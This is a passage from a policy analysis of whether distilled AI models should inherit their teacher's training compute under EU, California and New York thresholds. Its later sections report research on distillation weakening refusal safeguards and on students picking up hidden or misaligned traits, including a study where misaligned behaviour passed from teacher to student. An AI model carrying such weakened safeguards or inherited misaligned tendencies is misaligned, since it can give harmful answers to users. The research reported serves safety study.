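Anyone can count an open-weight model's parameters. If the developer also publishes the number of training tokens, the formula from the first section gives the compute. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Epoch AI gets 3.8×10^25 FLOP this way. The hardware method in the previous section gave 4.4×10^25, only about 16% more, assuming that the chips achieved 40% of their peak speed.

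Some developers publish a model's weights but not the amount of training data. OpenAI says that training its open-weight gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, but gives no exact token count. These chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and Epoch AI's methods guide, *Estimation*, puts typical efficiency in large training runs at 30–50% of peak speed. Training therefore took between 2.2×10^24 and 7.5×10^24 FLOP, depending on the number format and efficiency. This range is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but a student that added 4×10^24 FLOP to its teacher's compute could fall on either side of the threshold.

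### Estimating a closed teacher: GPT-4o

OpenAI has not published the size or training compute of GPT-4o, which Microsoft used to help train phi-4. Outsiders have to estimate both from GPT-4o's test scores, its answers and whatever is known about OpenAI's resources.

Epoch AI estimated GPT-4o's training compute from its test scores. For each of several standard tests, it plotted the scores of models with known training compute and fitted a curve. It then found the compute at which each curve reached GPT-4o's score and took the median, 3.8×10^25 FLOP. When Epoch AI tried the method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0.

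Some of those errors would have changed a model's legal status by wrongly placing it above the EU's threshold. The method estimated 1.5×10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which actually took 7.9×10^24, and 2.0×10^25 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which took 6.3×10^24.

Another approach estimates a model's size from how much text and how many facts it has memorized. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, had models continue passages from famous works such as *Alice in Wonderland*, which larger models memorize better. Comparing GPT-4o's results with those of models of known size gave a minimum of 111 billion parameters. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models about increasingly obscure facts, because storing more facts takes more parameters. GPT-4o answered 65.4% correctly, which on Li's scale corresponds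 to about 390 billion parameters, with a 90% range from roughly 120 billion to 1.2 trillion.

Calculating training compute from a model's size also requires the number of training tokens. The table assumes 15 trillion, about as many as Llama 3.1 was trained on. The table's first row is the range Epoch AI used to estimate how OpenAI spent its compute budget.

| Basis of the estimate | GPT-4o's training compute (FLOP) |
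|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 10th to 90th percentile range | 1×10^25 to 5×10^25 |
| Test scores, allowing for a fivefold error | 7.6×10^24 to 1.9×10^26 |
| Memory of famous texts | At least 1.0×10^25 |
| Memory of obscure facts | 1.1×10^25 to 1.1×10^26 |

The last two rows also assume that GPT-4o uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts. DeepSeek's R1 uses 37 billion of its roughly 670 billion, so a calculation based on all of them would overstate its training compute by a factor of about 18. If GPT-4o has this design, even the minimum in the third row could be too high.

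List prices are little help in estimating a teacher's training compute. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that models using similar numbers of parameters per token can have different list prices. A public remark about training cost narrows the estimate somewhat. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch AI estimated that its training used between 1.1×10^25 and 1.0×10^26 FLOP.

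The training compute of newer closed models is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI doesn't apply its test-score method to reasoning models, because they use extra compute when answering. For GPT-5.5, Li gives a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. Li's estimates also fall when a model declines more questions. Li estimates about 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 236 billion for the later Opus 4.8, and attributes the drop to more frequent refusals rather than a smaller model.

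Outsiders also can't assume that a newer or better model took more compute to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5, even though it was better at many tasks.

### When a threefold error changes the result

Under full inheritance, an error in the teacher's compute carries over almost unchanged to the student's total. The teacher of the 3-billion-parameter student in the first section took 4.8×10^25 FLOP to train. If an outsider's estimate of that figure were wrong by up to a factor of three in either direction, the student's total could come out anywhere from 1.7×10^25 to 1.45×10^26 FLOP. That whole range is above the EU's threshold, but the student could fall on either side of the 10^26 threshold in California and New York.

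With the Commission's 30% margin, only estimates between about 7.7×10^24 and 1.4×10^25 FLOP leave it unclear whether the true total exceeds the EU's threshold. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, that range widens to between 3.3×10^24 and 3×10^25 FLOP. Many models that matter to regulators are in the wider range.

Phi-4 would probably exceed the EU's threshold if GPT-4o's training compute were added to its own. It is less certain whether phi-4 would also exceed 10^26, because two of the ranges in the table extend past that figure.

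The EU avoids most of this difficulty by not counting the teacher's training compute. It does count the compute used to generate private training text, which also depends on the teacher's size, but uncertainty about that size matters less here. Generating a trillion tokens with GPT-4o would take about 2×10^23 FLOP if the model had 111 billion parameters and 2.4×10^24 if it had 1.2 trillion, both well below 10^25.

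### Reasonable estimates, itemised reports and a cost threshold

Casper and colleagues would let developers use reasonable estimates when they can't get exact figures, such as when a company queries another company's closed model. The developer would base its estimate on what it knows about the model and the market price of compute, much as accountants estimate the fair value of an asset. It would list each activity in an itemised report, with the calculation and a justification for any estimate. Regulators could publish accepted methods and error margins.

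An itemised report lets an auditor check the reasoning, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate. A developer that used GPT-4o as a teacher could choose the method with the lowest result, document it fully and still be wrong by a factor of several. Another developer could report a different figure for the same teacher. A regulator could prevent such inconsistencies by publishing one official estimate for each widely used closed model. The same amount of teacher compute would then count toward every student of that model, even if the estimate was wrong.

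Casper and colleagues also want separate thresholds for cost and compute, so a developer who stays below one may still exceed the other. This helps when a developer buys outputs from a closed model, because an invoice shows what the developer paid even if nobody outside the teacher's company knows how much compute the teacher used.

A developer can't tell from the invoice what the teacher cost to train, though. If a service charged $10 per million tokens, a set of 4.3 billion tokens, the size of the one DeepSeek used for R1's students, would cost $43,000. At the prices used earlier, training a teacher with 3.8×10^25 FLOP would cost about $27 million. A developer would have to buy 500 billion tokens to reach the $5 million minimum in New York's old distillation clause. A cost threshold would therefore cover developers who buy enough text to pre-train a model, but miss those who buy a small,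 carefully chosen set.

This is less of a problem for Casper and colleagues, who don't ask developers to count the compute used to train a closed teacher. If a rule did count all of that compute, their proposals would leave the largest number in the total uncertain.

The European Commission's guidelines suggest another way to handle missing figures. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company can't find or estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 10^23 FLOP if it is not.

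The same defaults would work for closed teachers, but full inheritance would have almost the same effect as status inheritance. Every student of a systemic-risk model would start at 10^25 FLOP and cross the threshold at its first training step. Students of other closed models would start at 10^23 FLOP, too low for the inherited compute to matter much.

### Teachers that developers deny using

The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Adversarial Distillation* (February 2026) distinguishes authorised distillation, which takes place within one company or under a permissive open-model licence, from adversarial distillation, which often involves covert access and breaks the teacher's terms of use. According to the brief, an adversarially distilled student can copy the teacher's abilities without its safety measures, and detection is difficult because people use the same techniques for legitimate purposes.

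Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The accusation doesn't prove that a particular model learned from a particular teacher. A teacher's developer can see which accounts sent unusual numbers of requests, but not how the answers were used. Only the student's developer has the full training data.

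It is also unclear how much distillation helps such companies catch up. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can make up for part of a tenfold disadvantage in compute, but probably not all of it. Epoch AI suggests MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, which could noticeably improve a model in the later stages of training.

Under full inheritance, any use of a teacher adds all of its training compute to the student's total, regardless of how much the teacher helped. Generating 100 billion tokens with the 400-billion-parameter teacher takes 8×10^22 FLOP, but the student would inherit 4.8×10^25 FLOP. The student's legal status could therefore depend entirely on whether a regulator believed an accusation that its developer had used the teacher.

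The rule would also discourage honesty, because a developer that successfully denied using a forbidden teacher would avoid both a large compute total and an admission that it broke the teacher's terms.

### Recognising a teacher from its student's outputs

A student's answers can provide evidence about its teacher. Li took obscure questions that two models had both answered wrongly and counted how often their wrong answers matched. Models with the same underlying weights matched on about 30–55% of these questions, while the median for models from different companies was zero. Li interprets 10–30% as a sign of shared ancestry, which could mean distillation or further training of the same model.

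Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 had the clearest match with other companies' models. It shared 36–50% of its wrong answers with each of four models: GPT-4o, a Llama model, a Mistral model and a Qwen model. Li considers this consistent with training on text from a mixture of models. To count a teacher's full training compute toward ERNIE 4.5, a regulator would still have to work out which of the four, if any, Baidu had used.

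Similarity between two models doesn't alone show which learned from the other, or whether both learned from a third. They might also have picked up the same mistakes from public web pages. Li suspects that one Llama 3.1 model resembled so many others because it was a popular source of synthetic data.

The samples are often small too. OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4 gave the same wrong answer on 8 of the 21 questions they both got wrong (38%). Li considers this worth following up, but not enough to rule out an innocent explanation. A regulator could reasonably request training records based on such a result, but it would be weak grounds for adding more than 10^25 FLOP to a model's total.

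### Telling customers a compute band

Developers of closed models could disclose training compute without publishing exact figures. A law could require them to state which of four bands a model's training compute falls into: below 10^23 FLOP, 10^23 to 10^25, 10^25 to 10^26, or above 10^26. The band would be enough to show which thresholds a student exceeds, unless its teacher's compute is just below one.

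A regulator could handle those cases confidentially. Providers must already report the training compute of models above 10^25 FLOP to the European Commission, so a student's developer would only need to name the teacher and report its own compute. For closed general-purpose models below that threshold, the AI Office can request technical documentation on their training.

Companies might object that compute figures are trade secrets, and Casper and colleagues recognise that sharing sensitive information with regulators carries a security risk. Reporting a band would reveal much less than reporting an exact figure. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o already fits within a single band, so competitors would learn little from the published band that they couldn't work out themselves.

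The AI Act already requires providers to give documentation to companies that build a model into their own systems. Training a student on a model's outputs is a different use, so the EU would probably need a new rule to make providers disclose a range for the teacher's training compute. Publishing the range would work better than giving it only to customers who train students, because companies that forbid the use of their models to train competitors could say they have no such customers. Regulators could also use the published range once they had identified a teacher that was used despite such a ban.

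Under full inheritance, the teacher's band would have to cover the compute it inherited as well as the compute used in its own training. A company whose closed model learned from another closed model would need that other model's band before it could state a band for its own model.

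## Would nearly every small model cross the regulatory thresholds?

Whether a small model would cross depends on the threshold and the teacher. If a teacher's full training compute counted toward its students, nearly every distilled small model would cross the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, but many already do on their own compute. Students of OpenAI's GPT-4o would cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but students of DeepSeek's R1 would not. Only the largest recent teachers could put a student over the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California and New York.

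### Eleven small models and their teachers

The European Commission estimated the training compute of eight widely used models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, and six of them exceed 10^23 FLOP even without counting a teacher model's compute.

The next table covers eleven small open-weight models released since the start of 2025 whose developers say they used a teacher. A model counts as small here if it uses at most 32 billion parameters per token. Each model's own compute comes from the formula in the first section. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives exact token counts for Google's Gemma models, while *Ministral 3* (2026), the French company Mistral's report on its small models, gives only a range of 1 to 3 trillion tokens for each. The figures for GPT-4o and for Behemoth, Meta's largest Llama 4 model, are Epoch AI's estimates, and the Behemoth figure is preliminary because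 Meta was still training the model.

| Model | Own compute (FLOP) | Teacher and starting weights (FLOP) | Total under full inheritance (FLOP) | Highest threshold passed alone | Highest threshold passed with inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.2×10^22 | Unnamed teacher: unknown | Unknown | None | Unknown |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.6×10^22 | Unnamed teacher: unknown | Unknown | None | At least 10^23 |
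| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6×10^23 | Unnamed teacher: unknown | Unknown | 10^23 | At least 10^23 |
| Ministral 3 3B Base | 1.8×10^22 to 5.4×10^22 | Mistral Small 3.1: unknown | Unknown, probably below 10^25 | None | 10^23 |
| Ministral 3 14B Base | 8.4×10^22 to 2.5×10^23 | Mistral Small 3.1: unknown | Unknown, probably below 10^25 | None or 10^23 | 10^23 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.3×10^23 | Largest Qwen3: 4.8×10^24 | 4.9×10^24 | 10^23 | 10^23 |
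| Qwen3 14B | 3.0×10^24 | Largest Qwen3: 4.8×10^24 | 7.8×10^24 | 10^23 | 10^23 |
| R1's 1.5B student | About 10^20 | R1: 3×10^24; Qwen weights: 1.7×10^23 | 3.2×10^24 | None | 10^23 |
| R1's 32B student | About 2×10^21 | R1: 3×10^24; Qwen weights: 3.5×10^24 | 6.5×10^24 | None | 10^23 |
| phi-4 (14B) | 8.4×10^23 | GPT-4o: 3.8×10^25 | 3.9×10^25 | 10^23 | 10^25 |
| Llama 4 Scout (17B per token) | 4.1×10^24 | Behemoth: 5.2×10^25 | 5.6×10^25 | 10^23 | 10^25 |

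Five of the eleven models clearly pass 10^23 FLOP on their own training compute. If their teachers' compute also counted, at least ten would. The eleventh, the smallest Gemma, would too unless its teacher took less compute to train than the 4-billion-parameter Gemma did.

Only phi-4 and Scout clearly cross the 10^25 threshold. Six models probably stay below it, and it is unknown whether the three Gemmas cross it. None of the known totals reaches 10^26.

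These totals leave out the teachers' own teachers and most generation compute, which developers seldom publish, so the true figures for some of the six could be higher. The Qwen3 students are the closest to the threshold. Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model uses 22 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 4.8×10^24 FLOP. But Alibaba also lists the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 as a teacher. That model took more compute than the largest one, about 6.9×10^24 FLOP, because it uses all of its parameters for every token.

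With the 32-billion-parameter teacher, the 14-billion-parameter student's total is 9.9×10^24 FLOP using the rounded sizes in the models' names, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. Using the exact sizes, 14.8 and 32.8 billion, raises the total to 1.03×10^25 and puts the student over the threshold. If a student learned from both teachers, their training would add 1.17×10^25 FLOP to its total, so even the 600-million-parameter Qwen3 would cross.

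Mistral's Ministral base models are less likely to cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Their teacher, Mistral Small 3.1, has 24 billion parameters, so it would have needed more than 60 trillion training tokens to push them over, far more than the 36 trillion used to train Qwen3. However, *Ministral 3* reports that Mistral fine-tuned the chat versions on logits from a different teacher, the closed model Mistral Medium 3. If training Medium 3 took more than 10^25 FLOP, every Ministral chat model would be over the threshold while its base version stayed under it.

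Whether the Gemma 3 models would cross a regulatory threshold depends on their teacher, which Google hasn't named. Epoch AI estimates that training took 1.6×10^25 FLOP for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 5×10^25 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. If Google used either of them, or a newer flagship, all the Gemma 3 models would cross, including the one with a billion parameters.

### The largest teachers of late 2026

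Teacher models have grown a lot since GPT-4o. The largest known training run listed by Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an essay by the AI hardware commentator Nesov, puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3×10^27 FLOP and suggests that Anthropic's Mythos 5 is probably one of them. A calculation in the discussion of *My picture of the present in AI* gives the same figure, assuming a company ran 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three months at 40% of peak speed.

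Neither figure for Mythos comes from Anthropic, and both depend on guesses about how many chips the company had. But even if the true figure were a tenth of the estimate, every student of such a model would still pass 10^26.

With a teacher of this size, all eleven models in the table would exceed every threshold in the EU, California and New York. The smallest Gemma's total would be 1.3×10^27 FLOP, and its own compute would be about a hundred-thousandth of that.

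Generation compute also matters more when the teacher is very large. Nesov estimates that the 2026 model uses 1.3 trillion parameters for each token. Generating a trillion tokens with it would take 2.6×10^24 FLOP, and 3.8 trillion about 10^25. The EU already counts generation compute for private text, so a developer who pre-trained a small model on that much of the teacher's text would cross the systemic-risk threshold even without an inheritance rule. Inheritance would still matter for developers who buy a small set of examples, because generating 4.3 billion tokens, the amount DeepSeek used for R1's students, would take only about 10^22 FLOP.

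A developer who wanted to stay below 10^25 FLOP could also choose a teacher such as R1, whose training used only 3×10^24. The rule would then change which teachers developers use without necessarily changing how good their students are.

### How many models would the rule add?

Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP, plus 22 that might be. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), at least 324 models had probably passed the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP by May 2025.

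Roughly 290 models were between the two thresholds. The number that would move above 10^25 depends on what share of them had a teacher above it. Nobody has measured that share, so the next table gives results for three assumed values.

| Share of the 290 with a teacher above 10^25 | Models added | Models above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33 |
| 10% | 29 | 62 |
| 25% | 73 | 106 |
| 50% | 145 | 178 |

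Even the lowest of these shares nearly doubles the number of models above the threshold. The true increase could be larger, because the calculation leaves out students below 10^23 and many fine-tuned versions of existing models. Epoch AI counts only training runs that pass a threshold by themselves, so it treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed each threshold in later years. They assume that total AI compute grows about fourfold a year and that developers spend 30–40% of it on training models they release. They then divide that training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. When they applied the method to 2020–2023, the actual counts fell within its 90% ranges.

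One median forecast for the end of 2026 is 77 models above 10^25 FLOP and 24 above 10^26. Epoch AI forecasts a similar number above 10^26, about 30 by the start of 2027, though its estimates range from 10 in its cautious scenario to 80 in its aggressive one.

To estimate the effect of full inheritance, suppose that each model above a threshold has the same average number of students that would otherwise be below it:

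models above the threshold = forecast × (1 + students per model)

| Threshold and date | Forecast (90% range) | With one student per model | With five students per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25, end of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 154 | 462 |
| 10^25, end of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 330 | 990 |
| 10^26, end of 2026 | 24 (12–38) | 48 | 144 |
| 10^26, end of 2028 | 81 (45–148) | 162 | 486 |

DeepSeek itself released six students of R1, so five students per model may not be as high a figure as it sounds. Many large models probably have no documented students, but customers of a popular paid service could have made hundreds from its model.

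Kumar and Manning warn that their medians are likely too low, because the database they use covers only notable models, such as widely used or highly cited ones. The undercount is small near the frontier and grows for models far below it, where most students are. However, some of the models they count will never reach the European market, which biases the medians upward.

"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" also considers a threshold that moves with the technology, such as one covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest. It forecasts that this threshold would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, while the number above a fixed threshold keeps rising. Full inheritance would undo much of that advantage. Since a student's total is never below its teacher's, every student of the largest model would be covered, and the count would again depend on how many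 students people make.

### How common is distillation among small models?

Distillation seems to be common, but the evidence is limited. Epoch AI calls it increasingly standard practice at the leading companies, citing Llama 4 as an example but no survey. The table of eleven models doesn't show how common distillation is, because it includes only models with a teacher.

Slightly better evidence comes from the models that developers see as their competitors. *Ministral 3* compares Mistral's models with Gemma 3 and Qwen3, the obvious rivals of similar size, and all three families used distillation from larger models. But three families of open-weight models are a tiny sample, and companies that publish their weights may work differently from those that don't.

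A company with large models does not always use them as teachers. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "was not trained in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model", although Sonnet is not a small model by this section's definition.

Evidence about undisclosed teachers is even weaker. The research company Andon Labs found that GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, often identifies itself as Claude. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence, because GLM-5 could have learned to do this from chatbot answers on the web. For these reasons, the 10%, 25% and 50% shares in the earlier table are only guesses, and a regulator would need to ask developers directly for better figures.

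### What crossing would mean for a small developer

The three thresholds have very different consequences.

| Threshold | Revenue test | Main duties for a small developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^23 | None | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| EU, 10^25 | None | The same, plus evaluating and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure |
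| California and New York, 10^26 | Heavier duties only above $500 million a year | A short public report on each new model, and reports of critical safety incidents |

In the EU, a small developer has the same basic duties as Google once its model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk, but has to make that case itself.

Crossing the threshold would add more duties for open-weight developers than for others. The EU exempts free and open-source models from some of the documentation duties, on certain conditions, but under the European Commission's guidelines, systemic-risk models lose this exemption. The developer of a small open model would therefore have to meet those documentation duties as well as the new systemic-risk duties. One of the new duties, protecting the model's weights from theft, would also make little sense after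 release, since anyone can download them.

The potential fine can be out of proportion to the cost of the project. At the prices used earlier, R1's smallest student used about $70 of compute of its own. If someone spent the same $70 fine-tuning a model on text from GPT-4o, full inheritance would make the result a presumed systemic-risk model. The maximum fine for a small company would be €15 million.

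Most people who fine-tune a small model on a large model's answers currently stay under the limit set by the EU's one-third rule for modified models, described in the previous section. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model took about 10^20 FLOP, and the limit, a third of the original model's compute, is about 5.5×10^22. But if the teacher's compute counted as part of the modification, R1's 3×10^24 FLOP would put DeepSeek far over the limit, and the same would happen to almost anyone else who did this kind of fine-tuning.

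California's and New York's laws would burden small developers much less. Under full inheritance, a start-up that distilled Grok 4 would become a frontier developer, but most of the demanding duties, such as publishing a safety framework and assessing catastrophic risks, would apply only if the company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The start-up would still have to publish a report, though according to Morrison Foerster this could be an ordinary model card containing the required items. It would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. New York, unlike California, exempts accredited universities doing academic research.

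A revenue test like this removes most of the burden on small companies, and the EU could add one if it ever adopted inheritance. But revenue is a poor measure of risk. A new company with billions in investment and few customers would escape the heavier duties, and so would a small group that released a dangerous model for free.

### Too many models, and still the wrong ones

When Pistillo and Villalobos proposed extending the rules to distilled models, they argued that the burden on regulators would be manageable because, as of December 2024, fewer than 20 organisations had developed models above 10^25 FLOP and fewer than 40 had developed models above 10^24 FLOP.

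However, those figures count the companies that can afford to train a large teacher, while anyone who can download the teacher's weights or pay for its answers can train a student. Pistillo and Villalobos partly concede this in a footnote, where they say distillation is cheap enough for the number of developers to rise sharply. Their example is Orca, a 13-billion-parameter student of ChatGPT and GPT-4 made by a team of six. Orca shows how few people distillation takes, but not that tiny companies were already doing it, since the team worked at Microsoft.

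Even without inheritance, Kumar and Manning expect the growing number of models to strain regulators. They suggest either hiring more staff and lightening the duties for less risky models, or taking some models out of scope. Full inheritance would instead bring more models into scope, at the bottom of the range, where the typical model is least likely to matter.

The case for accepting this burden is that some small models are much better than their own training compute suggests. In Mistral's tests, the 8-billion-parameter Ministral base model beat the 12-billion-parameter Gemma on four of five measures, including a mathematics test (62.6% to 48.7%), although its own training took between an eighteenth and a sixth as much compute as Gemma's. A regulator who looked only at each model's own compute would have rated Gemma as the more capable.

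Adding the teacher's compute doesn't reliably fix the ranking. At the EU's 10^25 threshold, full inheritance would cover phi-4, because its teacher was GPT-4o, but none of R1's four Qwen students. Yet even the weakest of those students outscored GPT-4o on problems from a mathematics competition, as the second section described. DeepSeek needed much less compute to train a teacher that was better at this kind of problem.

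Exempting students below a minimum cost, as New York's repealed clause did, would reduce the burden. That clause's $5 million minimum would have excluded all eleven models in the table, since even Scout's own compute cost only about $3 million at the prices used earlier. A $100,000 minimum would still cover Scout, phi-4, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and the larger Qwen3, but would exempt nearly all hobbyists who fine-tune models.

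It would also exempt R1's 32-billion-parameter student, which was far better at competition mathematics than GPT-4o and whose own compute cost DeepSeek about $1,400. Mistral's experience suggests that this student is not an exception. *Ministral 3* reports that a stronger teacher did not produce a better student in pre-training but did help in the later stages, which usually take far less compute. So the students that gain most from a powerful teacher may be among the cheapest to make, and no minimum cost can separate them from the hobby projects. For those models, the EU would have to rely on its power to designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its test results.

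## Should a student be exempt if its teacher is already regulated?

A student should not be automatically exempt because its teacher is already regulated. Tests of a large teacher usually give an upper limit for what a smaller student can do, so a developer has little reason to repeat them all. But distillation often weakens a model's safeguards, and an assessment of the teacher can't show by how much.

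Lawmakers who adopted full inheritance could soften it in at least five ways:

- exempt students that a company distils from its own regulated teacher
- exempt students of any regulated teacher (a blanket exemption)
- limit the student's duties to whatever distillation changed
- exempt students that cost less than a set amount to make
- leave out the compute of open-weight teachers

The EU already has rules that resemble most of these, although it wrote them for other purposes.

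### Why test the same abilities twice?

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which companies can voluntarily follow to meet their duties under the AI Act, shows how much work a second assessment could involve. Signatories must assess every systemic-risk model for four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Under the code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. At 20 days each, testing the twenty specialist students from the fourth section for all four dangers, one after another, would take one team 1,600 working days, or more than six years.

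Much of that work would be repetition. If the teacher can't help anyone build a weapon, a much smaller model trained on its answers probably can't either. The code reflects this reasoning in general terms, since companies need not repeat earlier model assessments that are still appropriate. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the code's drafting also say they assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties.

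The teacher's results are a less reliable limit on the student's abilities if the student is larger than its teacher, or if its developer later trains it in other ways. They also measure only abilities, so they don't show whether the student refuses to use those abilities for harm.

### Safeguards often weaken

Developers train finished models to refuse harmful requests. Researchers test this by sending harmful prompts and measuring the attack success rate, the percentage of prompts that get a harmful answer.

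In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three small models that already had safety training. Each learned from a larger safety-trained model of the same family, using about 15,000 harmless instructions and answers. The researchers formatted this text either as a chat, with the special markers that separate speakers, or as plain text. For each student, the table shows the test on which distillation did the most damage.

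| Student | Test | Attack success before | After distillation, chat format | After distillation, plain text | Same data without a teacher, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 39.8% | 29.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 51.4% | 19.2% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 30.8% | 17.8% | 31.9% |

A safety-trained teacher did not protect any of these students. For Gemma and Qwen, training on the same data without a teacher did slightly more damage, so the extra training may matter more than the teacher. The format also made a big difference, and nobody assessing the teacher would have had a reason to test it.

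*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports an attempt to make small models safer by training them on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini, a paid service. Attacks succeeded against the teacher 3.1% of the time. Against one student, Qwen3-8B, the success rate rose from 5.7% before distillation to 8.3% after it, and the other students also became less safe overall.

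The results for R1's students are mixed. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, compared all six with related models that had not learned from R1. On multiple-choice questions, four students were worse at recognising risky content, by 3.5 to 9.8 percentage points, and two were better. But when asked risky questions directly, four students gave harmful answers less often than their counterparts. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, because the counterparts were instruction-tuned, while DeepSeek built at least one student from a base version without that tuning.

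Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned R1 and its students on about 50,000 examples, which made them safer without a notable loss of reasoning ability. A student's safety therefore depends a good deal on what its own developer does after distillation.

Safeguards can sometimes carry over from teacher to student. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) took a teacher that had learned safe behaviour during pre-training and distilled it on-policy into two larger Llama models. After further fine-tuning, which tends to weaken safeguards, attacks on these students succeeded about 12% of the time, less often than with the other training methods. With a cruder way of matching the two models' vocabularies, attacks on one student succeeded nearly 24% of the time. A customer of a paid service might not be able to use the better method, because it needs the teacher's scores for the student's answers.

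*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that students' safety varied with the choice of teacher, but not in proportion to the teacher's size or capability. A regulator therefore can't assume that a more capable teacher will produce a safer student.

### Hidden traits pass mostly between related models

A student can also pick up traits from its teacher that nobody intended to pass on. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in a 2026 *Nature* study. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a model to love owls and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They remove anything that could refer to owls, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers. The copy then names owls as its favourite animal more often than a control model trained on ordinary numbers.

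van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 filtered sequences per teacher, and added politicians. A Qwen control model named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers. After training on numbers from a Trump-favouring teacher, another copy did so in about 78%. The effect was smaller in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, and some of Qwen's animal preferences moved the wrong way.

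Filtering the data may not help. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to tell a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), which found subliminal learning in seven new tasks, argues that the main danger is a trait nobody has thought to test for.

The effect is much weaker between unrelated models, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026). In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured the difference in small models, most with 160 million parameters. They counted a student as affected if it was more likely than every control model to name the teacher's favourite animal.

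| How teacher and student are related | Students affected | Median increase among those affected (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

A 3-billion-parameter student trained from scratch would be in one of the lower rows, while a fine-tuned copy of the teacher would be near the top.

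Teachers can pass on harmful tendencies as well as harmless ones like a liking for owls. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misaligned behaviour passed from teacher to student even in on-policy distillation, where the teacher writes none of the training text.

The risk of inheriting hidden traits is a weaker argument against exemption than the loss of safeguards, because if an assessment missed a hidden trait in the teacher, the same tests would probably miss it in the student. But Tang and colleagues found that you can't fully predict what a teacher will pass on from its behaviour. They trained teachers to prefer bears, using documents with the key statements at either the start or the end. The teachers were similarly biased in both cases, but students picked up much less of the preference when the statements had been at the start.

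Even an exempt student should have to name its teacher, so that the regulator knows which students to check if someone later discovers a fault in the teacher.

### Students of the same developer

The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run and to include everything the provider does to the model afterward, so a version the provider fine-tunes doesn't count as a new model.

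This probably doesn't cover a student with a large pre-training run of its own. The Commission describes such a run as foundational training on a large amount of data to build general capabilities, which fits the example student's 1 trillion tokens. The Commission also expects some students to be separate models, since its exception for parent models in distillation applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". A company could reply that the Commission gives distillation as one reason to interpret "model" broadly. That argument is stronger for a student made by removing some of the teacher's weights.

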